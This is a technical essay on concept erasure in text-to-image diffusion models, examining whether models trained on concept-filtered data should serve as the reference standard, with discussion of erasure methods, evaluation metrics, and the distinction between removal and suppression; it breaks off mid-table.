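# Models Trained on Concept-Filtered Data as the Reference Standard for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models

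## Diffusion models, concept erasure and training-data filtering

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that generates images from written descriptions. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned images, mostly scraped from the web, and the models learn whatever the collections contain, including the styles of living artists, the faces of real people and pornography. Concept erasure is the practice of editing a trained model so that it stops generating a target concept, which can be a style, an object, a person's likeness or a broad kind of content such as nudity. The editing method is called an eraser, and the edited model is called an erased model.

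The alternative is to remove images of the target concept from the training data and train a new model, called a filtered model, from scratch on the retained data. This takes far more compute, but many researchers treat the filtered model as the ideal result of erasure because no images of the concept influenced its weights.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

Training consists of adding noise to images and teaching a network to recognise the noise. For each training image $z_0$, the training program picks a random time step $t$ and mixes in random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

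$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows, so a small $t$ gives a slightly grainy image and the largest $t$ gives almost pure noise. The network receives the noisy image, the time step and an encoded caption $c$, and outputs a guess at the noise. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the average squared error of that guess:

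$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\|^2\,\right]$$

The network cannot recover the noise exactly, because many different clean images could lie beneath the same noisy one. The guess with the smallest expected error is the average of the possible noise values, weighted by how probable each is given the caption. Subtracting that average moves the noisy image towards what training images with such a caption look like. Training on photographs of churches puts the concept into the weights by shifting the average the network predicts for every noisy image that might turn out to be a church.

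To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise, removes a portion of it, and repeats, often for about 50 steps. The early steps determine the rough layout, and the later steps fill in the detail. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a portrait of the actor Paul Walker, in which the first steps produce a vague outline that could be anybody and his identity becomes clear only after a turning point.

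Most erasure research uses Stable Diffusion, an openly released model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides it into three parts. An autoencoder compresses an image into a much smaller array of numbers, called a latent, and converts the denoised latent back into an image. Noising and denoising both happen on latents, which saves computation. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors called embeddings. It usually comes from CLIP, a separate model that matches images with captions. The denoising network, a U-Net, predicts the noise.

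The prompt reaches the denoising network through its cross-attention layers. In each layer, two matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$, convert every word's embedding into a "key" and a "value". Each region of the image forms a "query", and the better a query matches a word's key, the more that word's value contributes to the region. Several erasure methods change only these matrices.

Left to itself the prompt has a fairly weak pull on the image, so in practice the program strengthens it with classifier-free guidance. At each step it runs the network twice, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

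$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + w\,[\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\,]$$

The bracketed term is the prompt's contribution to the prediction. A guidance scale $w$ of 1 gives the ordinary prompted prediction, and larger values push the image harder towards the prompt. A typical setting is 7.5. The method works only if the network was also trained to denoise without captions.

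### Filtering the data or editing the model

Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, is a full-scale attempt at filtering. Its developers removed explicit images from the training data and trained again. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska et al., 2023) puts the training at 150,000 GPU-hours and tests the result on the 4,703 prompts of I2P, a benchmark of real users' prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from the earlier version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. The paper's own erasure method, applied to version 1.4, reduced the number to 134.

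These figures were a large part of the case for erasure, but they are weak evidence about filtering itself. The filter may have missed explicit images, or the model may have produced nudity by combining what it learned from the remaining images, and the counts do not distinguish between these explanations. The two releases are not a controlled experiment either. As Gandikota and colleagues point out, training is so expensive that it is hard to trace a model's behaviour to a particular change in the data. Users also complained that version 2.0 made worse pictures in general, which the filter may or may not have caused.

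Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024) note in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* that automatically scraped collections are extremely difficult to clean, and that even a perfect filter would not help with a model trained before the rules changed. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2023) start from the position that any creator should be able to withdraw their images at any time. A developer who met these requests by retraining would have to start from scratch each time.

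Developers can also block bad outputs or steer sampling away from them without changing the model. Both methods take little compute and work when users can reach the model only through a company's service, but once the weights and code are public, anyone can remove the safeguard. Erasure changes the weights, takes minutes or less, and usually needs no training data beyond what the model can generate. These advantages explain why erasure became the common choice, regardless of how the debate over its ideal result is resolved.

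### The main erasers

ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, runs guidance in reverse. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model and fine-tunes a second copy. For a given noisy latent, let $u$ be the frozen copy's noise estimate without a prompt, and $p$ its estimate when the prompt is the name of the target concept. The second copy learns to answer that name with the estimate

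$$u - \eta\,(p - u)$$

The difference $p - u$ is the prompt's contribution, as in the guidance formula. Here it is subtracted, so the concept's name pushes the image away from the concept, with a strength set by $\eta$. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers and suits artists' styles, which mostly appear when the prompt names the artist. ESD-u changes the other layers and suits nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't call for it.

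Seven other erasers recur in the research:

- Concept ablation, the method of Kumari and colleagues, fine-tunes the model to treat the target concept as a broader "anchor" concept, so that a prompt for Grumpy Cat yields an ordinary cat. It takes about five minutes.
- UCE, which Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, introduced, involves no training. It solves a least-squares problem for new cross-attention matrices that send the target's embedding where another phrase, such as "art" or an empty prompt, used to go, while holding a list of other concepts in place.
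- RECE applies UCE, calculates which embedding would still call up the target concept in the edited model, erases that as well, and repeats. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, report that the whole process takes three seconds.
- MACE first edits the cross-attention matrices so that neighbouring words in a prompt stop carrying traces of the target phrase. It then trains a small add-on to the weights for each concept and merges the add-ons, for up to 100 concepts at once.
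- STEREO, by Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), searches for adversarial prompts that bring the concept back, and then erases it in a single round of fine-tuning that uses an anchor concept.
- The task-vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model to produce the target concept, records how the weights moved, and subtracts a multiple of that movement from the original weights. No prompt enters the edit, which is meant to make it hold for any wording.
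- Gradient ascent trains the model on the target concept with the objective reversed, so that its noise predictions for such images get worse. When Kumari and colleagues tried a version of this, longer training produced increasingly noisy images and damaged related concepts.

### The usual yardsticks

Researchers judge an eraser on two things, whether the target concept has gone and whether everything else has survived.

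The most direct measure of whether an object class has been erased is classifier accuracy, the share of images generated from a prompt such as "an image of a church" that a standard image classifier labels "church". In the ESD paper, Gandikota and colleagues measured this for ten object classes with 500 images each. Erasure reduced average accuracy from 78.2% to 12.6%, but the effect varied by class: French horn fell from 99.6% to 0.4%, while church fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%. The unedited model scored just 15.6% on cassette players, so a low score there after editing is weak evidence that the erasure had any effect.

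Accuracy on plain prompts doesn't measure whether other prompts can still produce the concept. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* reports that paraphrases that evoke a concept without naming it consistently bypass UCE-type erasers. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) raises a deeper problem. A diffusion model given a string of random letters still produces a coherent picture. If a prompt asks for a dog, we would therefore expect a coherent picture without a dog both from a model that has lost the concept and from one that only fails to connect the word with it.

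The CLIP score measures how closely an image matches a piece of text by comparing their CLIP embeddings. A low score against the target's name counts as successful erasure, and a high score on ordinary captions counts as intact ability. The score can disagree with classifier accuracy. When Lu, Kriplani and colleagues tested seven erasers, gradient ascent had the second-best classifier accuracy on the erased concepts, at 0.6%, but the worst CLIP score, at 24.3. UCE had a better CLIP score, at 22.4, but worse classifier accuracy, at 4.4%. One likely reason is that gradient ascent tends to replace the target with one consistent substitute. If that substitute closely resembles the target, the CLIP score will stay fairly high even though the classifier assigns the image to a different class. Neither metric measures whether the substitute is a reasonable one.

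The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how different two sets of images are, so a lower score means they are more alike. It passes both sets through an image-recognition network, summarises each by the mean and covariance of its features, and computes the distance between the summaries. In erasure work, the generated images are usually prompted with captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Because FID pools thousands of ordinary scenes, it can miss damage to a model's ability to generate one artist's style or one breed of dog.

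FID also depends on the comparison set, which differs between papers. The ESD paper compared generated images with real photographs from COCO and found 14.50 for the original model and 13.68 for ESD-u, so the erased model scored better than the original. The paper's explanation is that COCO contains no nudity, so a model without nudity fits it more closely. Gong and colleagues compared against images generated by the original model, and there ESD-u scored 3.73 and UCE 1.82. The first comparison measures how realistic the images are, and the second measures how much the edit changed the model's output.

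Accuracy on unrelated concepts fills part of the gap because it tests specific, named concepts. In the ESD experiment, erasing one object class lowered average accuracy on the other nine from 78.2% to 63.2%. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues found accuracies on unrelated concepts ranging from 75.0% for UCE to 52.8% for STEREO and 52.2% for gradient ascent. The score covers only the concepts the experimenter chose to test. Concepts close to the target are the most vulnerable to damage, which Kim and Qi describe as under-studied, giving the example of other Impressionists after Van Gogh is erased.

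Counting every such loss against the erasure method has a further problem. A model trained without any Van Gogh paintings might well generate somewhat different Monets or be worse at swirling skies. Compared with the original model, these differences would look like collateral damage, although they would be a normal result of training without those paintings. How large they would be is an empirical question, and none of the yardsticks above measures it.

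### What to compare an erased model with

Most papers use the original model as the reference for everything except the target concept. Lu, Wang and colleagues, for instance, require the output of a model edited with MACE to stay close to the original's on unrelated prompts. There is no agreed reference for the target concept itself. Kumari and colleagues ask what the model should generate instead, and leave the choice of anchor to the user. Their distance measure rewards an erased model for moving away from the original on the target concept but doesn't specify where it should end up, so an ordinary cat, a blank wall and noise could all count as good replacements for Grumpy Cat.

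A filtered model would settle both halves of the comparison, since it has a definite response to the words "Grumpy Cat" and a definite level of skill with other cats. Not everyone agrees that erasure should aim to match such a model. Gandikota and colleagues distinguished their goal from machine unlearning, which tries to make a model behave as if particular training items had never been present. They argued that a concept such as nudity comes from a large and unknown part of the data, and they wanted to remove it without simulating the removal of known items. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) similarly treats erasure as suppressing a concept and unlearning as trying to reach a "never learned" state. On that view, an erased model could be better than a model trained without churches if it suppressed them more thoroughly. The choice of reference therefore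 depends on whether erasure is meant to undo the effect of the training images or to prevent the output, and an eraser can look successful under only one of these goals.

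## What it means to treat a filtered model as the standard

Let $D$ be the data that trained the original model, and let $D_c$ be the part of it that shows the target concept. The filtered model trains on the retained data, $D_r = D \setminus D_c$. Fuchi and Takagi (2024) give the example of Grumpy Cat in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*. If the original model was trained on LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned web images, $D_c$ is the set of images in it that contain Grumpy Cat. Under the standard, an erasure method succeeds to the extent that the erased model resembles the filtered one.

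The starting weights, the order of the images and the noise added during training are all random, so two runs on the same data give two different models. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines exact unlearning as producing an updated model that matches the distribution of models trained without the removed data.

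Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that two models trained on identical data may produce significantly different outputs for the same prompt. Two filtered models that differ only in their random seed therefore lie some distance apart, and it is unreasonable to expect an erased model to be closer to either one than they are to each other. An erased model's distance from a single filtered model is hard to interpret without the distance between two filtered models for comparison.

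### What "close" can mean

The loosest reading of "close" compares outputs on chosen prompts. Researchers check the erased model's outputs against a filtered model's, or more often just check whether a classifier still recognises the concept. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading this can be, using TOFU, a language-model benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors. TOFU's main score tests whether the unlearned and filtered models rate a fixed set of paraphrased answers alike, and zero is the ideal value. Using gradient ascent to remove 1% of the data improved the score from −20.73 to −5.03, but the model still reproduced some of the removed answers word for word. Scoring the original answers instead of the paraphrases gave −31.05.

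Image benchmarks have a similar weakness. UnlearnCanvas, a collection of images in 50 artistic styles, counts a style as erased when a classifier no longer detects it in the model's images. On this measure, ESD scored 100% and another eraser, EDiff, scored 98%. Cho and colleagues examined models trained without Van Gogh's style. When prompted for a Van Gogh, these filtered models produced the same wrong style, with browns, blues and wavy backgrounds, whatever the training seed. The erased models produced inconsistent or neutral styles. A classifier can give both kinds of model a perfect score, even though they behave quite differently.

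A stricter reading compares everything the two models could generate. For each prompt $y$, a model defines a probability distribution over images, $p(x \mid y)$, and the erased model is close if its distribution nearly coincides with the filtered model's for every prompt. The usual measure of the gap between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

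This divergence is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities over samples from $p$. It is zero only if the distributions are identical. Swapping $p$ and $q$ changes its value, so FADE, the score that Cho and colleagues propose, adds the divergences in both directions. This reading in principle covers prompts that nobody thought to test, but researchers still have to choose which prompts to sample.

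Two models can produce the same output for every input and still respond differently to more training, because training updates their weights, which may differ. For example, a toy network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, and output $abx$ computes the same function when $a = b = 1$ as when $a = 2$ and $b = 1/2$. But one small gradient step on a new example changes the product $ab$ by an amount proportional to $a^2 + b^2$, which is 2 for the equal weights and 4.25 for the unequal ones, so the network with unequal weights learns the new example more than twice as fast.

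An erased model could match a filtered one on every prompt and still regain the target concept after far less fine-tuning. Under the strictest reading of "close," the erased model should therefore need as much data and training to acquire the concept as the filtered model does. A method that only matches the filtered model's images may not meet this requirement, but exact unlearning does, because the weights it produces follow the same distribution as a filtered model's.

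Matching outputs is also weak evidence that the data's influence is gone. Luo and colleagues trained 502 models on two datasets, leaving out single training examples, and applied a membership inference attack, a statistical test of whether a given example was in the training data. The left-out examples had never entered training, yet the test missed many of these deletions. For 7.8% of the examples, it detected the deletion only when the researchers added internal activations that do not affect the model's predictions, and it missed some deletions even then. Where the test misses a deletion, an eraser that did nothing would look like perfect unlearning.

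They also prove that this is partly a matter of capacity. Suppose a test has to recognise the deletion of each of $n$ examples from $d$ shared measurements, using linear scores, and that its response to the wrong deletion may be at most a fraction $\rho$ of its response to the right one. Then

$$d \ge \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho^2}$$

For 10,000 examples and $\rho = 0.1$, the test needs about 100 measurements. These results do not carry over directly to concept filtering, which removes many images at once and should leave a larger trace than removing one example. But they show that a small set of test outputs can fail to distinguish a model trained on some data from one trained without it.

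### From single images to whole concepts

The comparison with a retrained model comes from research on deleting individual training items, which is older than text-to-image generation. Bogen and colleagues mention a method, more than two decades old, for removing examples from classifiers called support vector machines. Interest grew after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gave people a right to have their personal data erased. Machine-learning researchers commonly take that right to cover models trained on the data, although the legal question is still open. Deleting a whole model because one person asked would be extreme, and retraining takes a lot of computation, so researchers looked for algorithms that could produce the retrained model, or something like it, with less computation.

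Some methods give exactly the result of retraining without the deleted data. They split the data into shards and train a separate model on each, so deleting an item requires retraining only the model trained on its shard. Developers have to set this up before training, so it does not work for existing models. Other methods adjust the weights of a finished model and have proofs that, under certain assumptions, the result is similar to a retrained model. Bogen and colleagues note that researchers developed nearly all of these methods for classifiers and similar models, and that they do not transfer easily to generative ones.

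Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues (2025), in *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, apply the idea to image generators. Someone supplies a list $S$ of $k$ images out of the $n$ in the training set $D$, and the updated model should behave as if its developers had trained it on $D \setminus S$. Write $L_D$ for the average training loss over a set $D$. The loss of the retrained model then splits into two parts:

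$$L_{D \setminus S} = \frac{n}{n-k}\,L_D - \frac{k}{n-k}\,L_S$$

Training on the retained data is equivalent to training on all the data while subtracting a small amount of training on the deleted images. Gradient ascent on the deleted images does only the subtraction, so nothing preserves the model's other abilities.

The subtraction is tiny when the list is short. For one face among the 30,000 in CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity photographs, its weight is 1/29,999. Alberti and colleagues tested several methods by adding noise to the deleted face, letting the model restore it and scoring the similarity to the original photograph. Sixty steps of fine-tuning on the retained images left the similarity unchanged at 0.87. Gradient ascent reduced it to 0.02 but ruined the model, raising FID from 30.3 to 334.3. One version of their own method, which multiplies the subtraction by an extra factor, reached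 0.36 with an FID of 25.1, but the extra factor means the loss is no longer the retraining loss. Their table of results for the faces doesn't include a retrained model either, so even here the researchers used the standard as a definition and didn't measure against it.

In *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-Based Regularization*, Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2026) require the updated model to stop generating the deleted images "unless generalizable from" the retained ones. For example, deleting one photograph of a dog should not stop the model from generating dogs, since the other dog photographs still support the concept. If the deleted photograph's caption still produces a good picture of a dog, data unlearning has worked, but the same result would be a failure for someone trying to erase the concept of dogs. Jeong and colleagues also consider deletion requests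 that arrive over time, so the reference changes with each request. After 50 deletions, the updated model should resemble a model trained without any of the 50 images.

Concept erasure requires somebody to decide which images show the concept, whereas a request for data unlearning identifies the images to delete. A developer can be given one dog photograph to remove, but nobody has a list of all of them. Bogen and colleagues illustrate the problem with Spiderman. Removing the copyrighted images leaves photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween. Removing everything to do with him, including comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue, might stop the model from drawing him, but the model would also lose much else. Each rule about what counts gives a different $D_c$ and so a different filtered model, and an eraser can be close to one of these models and far from another.

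What a filtered model can draw depends on the rule used to filter its data. CommonCanvas, a text-to-image model, was trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, so its data contain no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. Bogen and colleagues suggest thinking of it as a "gold-standard" model in that respect. Given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", it can still draw something that resembles him, because the data include people's own photographs from places like Disney World. CommonCanvas is therefore a filtered model with respect to unlicensed copyrighted images, but not with respect to the character.

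Alberti and colleagues say that data unlearning has a "concrete gold standard", unlike concept unlearning. That seems a little too strong, because once a researcher fixes a rule for $D_c$, the filtered model for a concept is as well defined as the one for a list of images. But the rule is part of the definition, so if a paper reports closeness to "the" filtered model without stating its rule, readers can't tell which model was the reference.

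### The argument for the standard

The case for using filtered models as the standard has three steps:

1. A model that never trained on images of a concept lacks that concept.
2. Erasure aims at the model that would have existed without those images.
3. Closeness to that model therefore measures the success of an erasure.

Using a filtered model as the standard depends mostly on the claim that erasure aims to produce the model that would have existed if the concept had been filtered from the training data. If that is the aim, closeness to the filtered model measures success even if that model can still draw the concept. Success by this measure matters because the filtered model supposedly lacks the concept, but one objection is that a model may compose the concept from parts it did train on. A large distance from the filtered model is also ambiguous, since an erased model that outputs grey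 noise for "Grumpy Cat" may well have lost the concept but doesn't resemble any filtered model.

Cho and colleagues endorse the standard without reservation and call it clear. Fuchi and Takagi adopted it because they thought the usual reference, the original model's images, was unjustified. The original model makes mistakes. Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew Tokyo Tower in the wrong shape, and its pictures of R2D2 didn't match the prompt, so an eraser that altered either picture had not necessarily done any harm. They concluded that a retrained model's images should be the ground truth. However, they lacked the resources to train one, and CLIP's training data is not public, so they relied mainly on inspecting images by eye.

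Their own eraser takes less than ten seconds to train the text encoder to do worse on four real images of the target concept. Afterwards, the prompt "Snoopy" gives a dog, "banana" gives something like fruit, and "Eiffel Tower" gives another tower. ESD's pictures for "Eiffel Tower" had nothing to do with towers. A lower CLIP score against the erased concept's name counts as better erasure, so the metric would favour ESD, which scored 0.111 for "Eiffel Tower" against their 0.212. If a filtered model would draw some other tower, that ranking is the wrong way round.

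Fuchi and Takagi were guessing, though, about a model they had not trained. Hardly anyone would have predicted the brown and blue pictures that Cho and colleagues got from filtered models, which suggests that such guesses are unreliable. Fuchi and Takagi also played down changes to images of other concepts because their ground truth was a retrained model, not the original one. That may be right, but without a retrained model to compare against, one could defend almost any side effect the same way.

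When asked for the target concept, a model trained on filtered data can produce very different images from a model that has been through erasure. One earlier method erased the digit 0 from a generator of handwritten digits by steering requests for it towards random pixels. Alberti and colleagues object that the model should draw one of the digits 1 to 9 instead. In *TILDE*, George, Murata and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of concept erasure in general. They call a model retrained without the unwanted data the gold standard, and argue that most erasers suppress the concept without specifying which distribution of images the model should end up with.

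Other researchers reject the claim about the aim, as Gandikota and colleagues did when they introduced ESD. A recent example is *SELECT* (2025), which defines erasure entirely by comparison with the original model. Let $f_W$ be the original model's behaviour and $f_{W+\Delta}$ the edited model's. Let $c_t$ be the target concept, $a$ the anchor that should replace it, and $C_r$ the set of other concepts. The best edit is then

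$$\Delta^{\star} = \arg\min_{\Delta}\left[\,D\big(f_{W+\Delta}(c_t),\, f_W(a)\big) + \lambda\, D\big(f_{W+\Delta}(C_r),\, f_W(C_r)\big)\right]$$

where $D$ here is a measure of difference and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Both terms compare the edited model with something the original model does, and the ideal eraser suppresses the target as much as possible.

### Removing data or suppressing outputs

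Bogen and colleagues distinguish two aims, removal and suppression. Removal eliminates the influence of particular training data on a model's weights. Suppression makes a kind of content less likely to reach the user, either by changing the finished weights or by putting a filter around the model. Training a model on filtered data is removal. Almost all erasers are suppression methods under these definitions, since they start from weights that the target images helped to shape. Bogen and colleagues think such methods have more in common with alignment training than with unlearning. Comparing an erased model with a filtered one therefore holds a suppression method to a removal standard, which makes sense if people want removal.

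A filtered model is often a suitable standard for privacy requests. A person who never agreed to the use of their photographs objects to the training itself, and training a model without the photographs resolves that objection. As Bogen and colleagues observe, suppressing the model's outputs might not be a relevant remedy for lack of consent, and it may not matter whether the model can still infer things about the person from data that other people agreed to share.

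Other privacy worries concern outputs. A model retrained without one patient's data could still reveal something about that patient's health if it had trained on similar people and a user put the patient's details in the prompt. In a comparable 2019 case, the EU's Court of Justice required Google to keep certain search results from users in the EU, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. Someone who fears fake pictures of themselves wants similar suppression, which a filtered model may not provide.

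A filtered model is also a suitable standard for only some copyright concerns. It is a sensible reference for artists who ask a developer to withdraw their work, because they object to training on it. But under US copyright law, training on a work may be fair use, while courts are less likely to excuse an output that is substantially similar to the work. CommonCanvas's pictures of Mickey Mouse might therefore infringe even though its developers left unlicensed images out of the training data. Removal may also go too far by preventing lawful uses such as parody.

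Bogen and colleagues reject the use of a filtered model to prove independent creation, which is a defence against a claim of infringement. Even if a model trained without the plaintiff's work produces much the same picture, copies of the work, or other works derived from it, may remain in the retained data and influence the output. The randomness of training weakens the reverse argument, in which the plaintiff shows that the output changes once the work is removed.

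The standard fits safety aims worst, because the output is unwanted whatever its source. A company that wants its image generator never to produce nudity gains nothing from knowing that some nude images would have appeared after filtering as well. An invented case shows how badly closeness can mislead here. Suppose a filtered model produces nudity in 4% of its images for some set of prompts, perhaps because the filter missed some pictures. One eraser brings the rate down to 0.1% and another leaves it at 14%. If we sort images only into nude and not nude, the KL divergences in the two directions between rates $p$ and $q$ add up to

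$$(p - q)\left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right]$$

The model that generates 0.1% nudity is at a distance of 0.145 from the filtered model, and the model that generates 14% is at a distance of 0.136. The second model is therefore slightly better when judged by closeness to the filtered model, although it generates 140 times as much nudity.

Filtering for safety also runs into the boundary problem. Bogen and colleagues point out that someone could derive the formulas of toxic molecules from high-school chemistry, but that removing all of high-school chemistry to prevent this would be excessive. Removal is necessary in some cases, such as child sexual abuse material, which investigators have found in LAION. Developers may have to remove such images from the data regardless of what the model generates, although this doesn't guarantee that the model can't produce similar ones. Bogen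 and colleagues conclude that in many cases interested parties mainly care about suppressing outputs. If so, the claim that erasure aims at the model that would have existed if the data had been filtered describes only some of the requests that developers receive.

### A target derived from the original model

George and colleagues propose a target that suits suppression better, although they present it as an approximation to the filtered model. Of all the distributions that rarely show the concept, they choose the one closest to the original model's. This requires a measure of how strongly an image $x$ shows the concept, which they call the forget energy, $E(x)$. It is never negative, and it should be zero or small for images without the concept. Write $p_{\text{o}}$ for the original model's distribution, and let the prompts $y$ come from some fixed population. The problem is to minimise

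$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(\cdot \mid y) \,\|\, p_{\text{o}}(\cdot \mid y))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{y,\; x \sim p(\cdot \mid y)}[E(x)] \le \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the average amount of the concept that the developer will tolerate.

Lagrange multipliers solve it. Attach a multiplier $\beta \ge 0$ to the limit $\delta$, and for each prompt a multiplier $\mu(y)$ to the requirement that probabilities sum to one. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each $p(x \mid y)$ is zero:

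$$\log\frac{p(x \mid y)}{p_{\text{o}}(x \mid y)} + 1 + \beta E(x) + \mu(y) = 0$$

Solving for $p(x \mid y)$ gives $p_{\text{o}}(x \mid y)\,e^{-\beta E(x)}$ multiplied by $e^{-1-\mu(y)}$. The last factor is the same for every image, so it only makes the probabilities sum to one, and the result is

$$p^*(x \mid y) = \frac{p_{\text{o}}(x \mid y)\, e^{-\beta E(x)}}{Z(y)}, \qquad Z(y) = \int p_{\text{o}}(x \mid y)\, e^{-\beta E(x)}\,dx$$

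The KL divergence is strictly convex, so the minimum is unique. If the original model already stays under the limit, $\beta$ is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise $\beta$ increases until the average energy equals $\delta$. Images that show the concept lose probability, which is redistributed to the other images in proportion to the probability they had before. This reweighting is called tilting.

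In an invented example, the original model responds to a prompt with 50% images in the target style, 40% other paintings and 10% photographs. $E$ is 1 for the target style and 0 for everything else, and the limit applies to this prompt alone. A limit of 5% requires $e^{-\beta} = 1/19$, or $\beta \approx 2.94$, and gives 5% target style, 76% other paintings and 19% photographs. As the limit approaches zero, $\beta$ grows without bound and the split approaches 0%, 80% and 20%.

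A filtered model could give a different split, such as 0%, 60% and 40%, because it learned what "painting" means from different data. An eraser with an anchor could replace each image in the target style with an ordinary painting, which would give 0%, 90% and 10%.

| Distribution for the invented prompt | Target style | Other paintings | Photographs | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
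| Original model | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0 |
| Tilted, limit of 5% | 5% | 76% | 19% | 0.49 |
| Fully tilted | 0% | 80% | 20% | 0.69 |
| Target replaced by an anchor, "painting" | 0% | 90% | 10% | 0.73 |
| Filtered model | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0.80 |

The fully tilted distribution is always closer to the original than any other distribution without the target style. An eraser that matched it exactly would still differ from this filtered model, by 0.20 if we add the divergences in both directions, but that difference would not be an erasure error. Full tilting also gives the same result as running the original model behind a perfect filter that discards every image in the target style and generates a new one. Full tilting is suppression as Bogen and colleagues define it.

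Tilting and filtering would give the same answer if each model reproduced its training data exactly, caption by caption. Removing the target images and rescaling what remains under each caption is the same operation as full tilting, so the filtered model would also give 0%, 80% and 20%. Real networks, however, use the same weights for all captions, so removing the paintings under one caption can change what the model draws for another.

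The two also differ on prompts that name the concept, which matter most for erasure. If the original model produces Pikachu 99.9% of the time for the prompt "Pikachu in a forest", full tilting multiplies the probability of the remaining 0.1% by 1,000. The erased model's target would then consist entirely of the original model's failures to follow the prompt. A filtered model would be given a name that was absent from its training data, and its outputs might well be as consistent as those of the filtered models that Cho and colleagues prompted for a Van Gogh.

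Partial tilting has a weakness on the same prompts because it divides the odds of the target concept by $e^{\beta}$ whatever the prompt. With $\beta = 2.94$, a prompt that produced the concept 50% of the time now produces it 5% of the time, but one that produced it 99% of the time still does so 84% of the time. The limit $\delta$ applies to the average over prompts, so if enough prompts are harmless, the model can satisfy it while still producing the concept for most images when the prompt names it. In practice, George and colleagues set the strength of the penalty directly and train on prompts for the concept.

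To reach the tilted distribution, they fine-tune the model so that each denoising step changes by a controlled amount. Each noisy image $z_t$ has a weight $F_t(z_t)$, which is high when the remaining steps tend to end in images without the concept. The ratio of a step's new probability to its old one should equal $F_{t-1}(z_{t-1})/F_t(z_t)$. Multiplying these ratios from noise to image cancels every intermediate weight and leaves $F_0(z_0)/F_T(z_T)$. If the relation holds at every step, $F_0$ is proportional to $e^{-E}$, and $F_T$ is constant, then the finished images follow the tilted distribution. Training only approximates the relation, and George and colleagues do not claim that a low training loss ensures the right distribution, although in their tests the resulting eraser removed most targets almost completely.

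The result also depends on the energy. George and colleagues compute it from CLIP, by averaging an image's similarity to a few phrases such as "a photo of Pikachu". Images below a threshold of 0.22 get no penalty, and above it the penalty grows exponentially. When they removed the threshold, the model stopped drawing Pikachu, but its accuracy on related concepts fell from 0.76 to 0.08 and on general ones from 0.88 to 0.49. They expect ambiguous or highly compositional concepts to need a better measure than CLIP similarity. Tilting therefore shares the boundary problem with filtering, because the developer still has to decide which images show the concept, though the images are generated ones rather than training ones.

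The choice between the two targets depends on whether the goal is removal or suppression. After full tilting, the 80% of other paintings still come from a model that learned to paint partly from the target images. Tilting therefore does nothing for an artist who wanted their work out of the model, but it works for a company that wants a style out of its product, and it leaves the rest of the model nearly unchanged. George and colleagues can treat the tilted distribution as a stand-in for the filtered model only because they assume that filtering removes the target concept and leaves the rest of the distribution intact. Their derivation doesn't test that assumption, which would require training a filtered model and comparing it with the tilted distribution.

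## How a filtered model is built, and how clean it is

Filtering can fall short of George and colleagues' assumption because the filtered model may keep some knowledge of the target concept, and it may also lose other abilities. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) lists four decisions that affect the result: which concepts to filter, how to define them, how to detect them in the data, and which parts of the model to train from scratch.

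One study examined a proposal to remove images of children from the training data so that nobody can use the model to create abuse material. The filter is deliberately broader than the content it is meant to prevent, because a model trained on children and adult sexual content separately may combine the two. The study filtered out images of children rather than sexual content because "child" is a narrower and less ambiguous concept.

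Researchers filtering out Van Gogh's style could similarly remove only his work, or all of Post-Impressionism in case a model can assemble his style from his contemporaries. The broader filter makes it more likely that the model lacks his style, but the model also lacks many styles that an eraser should preserve, which makes it a worse reference.

### Deciding which images count

Creţu and colleagues count any depiction of a person under 18 as a child, including drawings, sculptures and images that show only part of the body. A model could learn what a child looks like from any of these. Van Gogh's style has no equivalent of an age limit, and the definition changes which images go:

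| Image in the training data | Rule: remove his own works | Rule: remove everything in his manner | Result of searching captions for "Van Gogh" |
|---|---|---|---|
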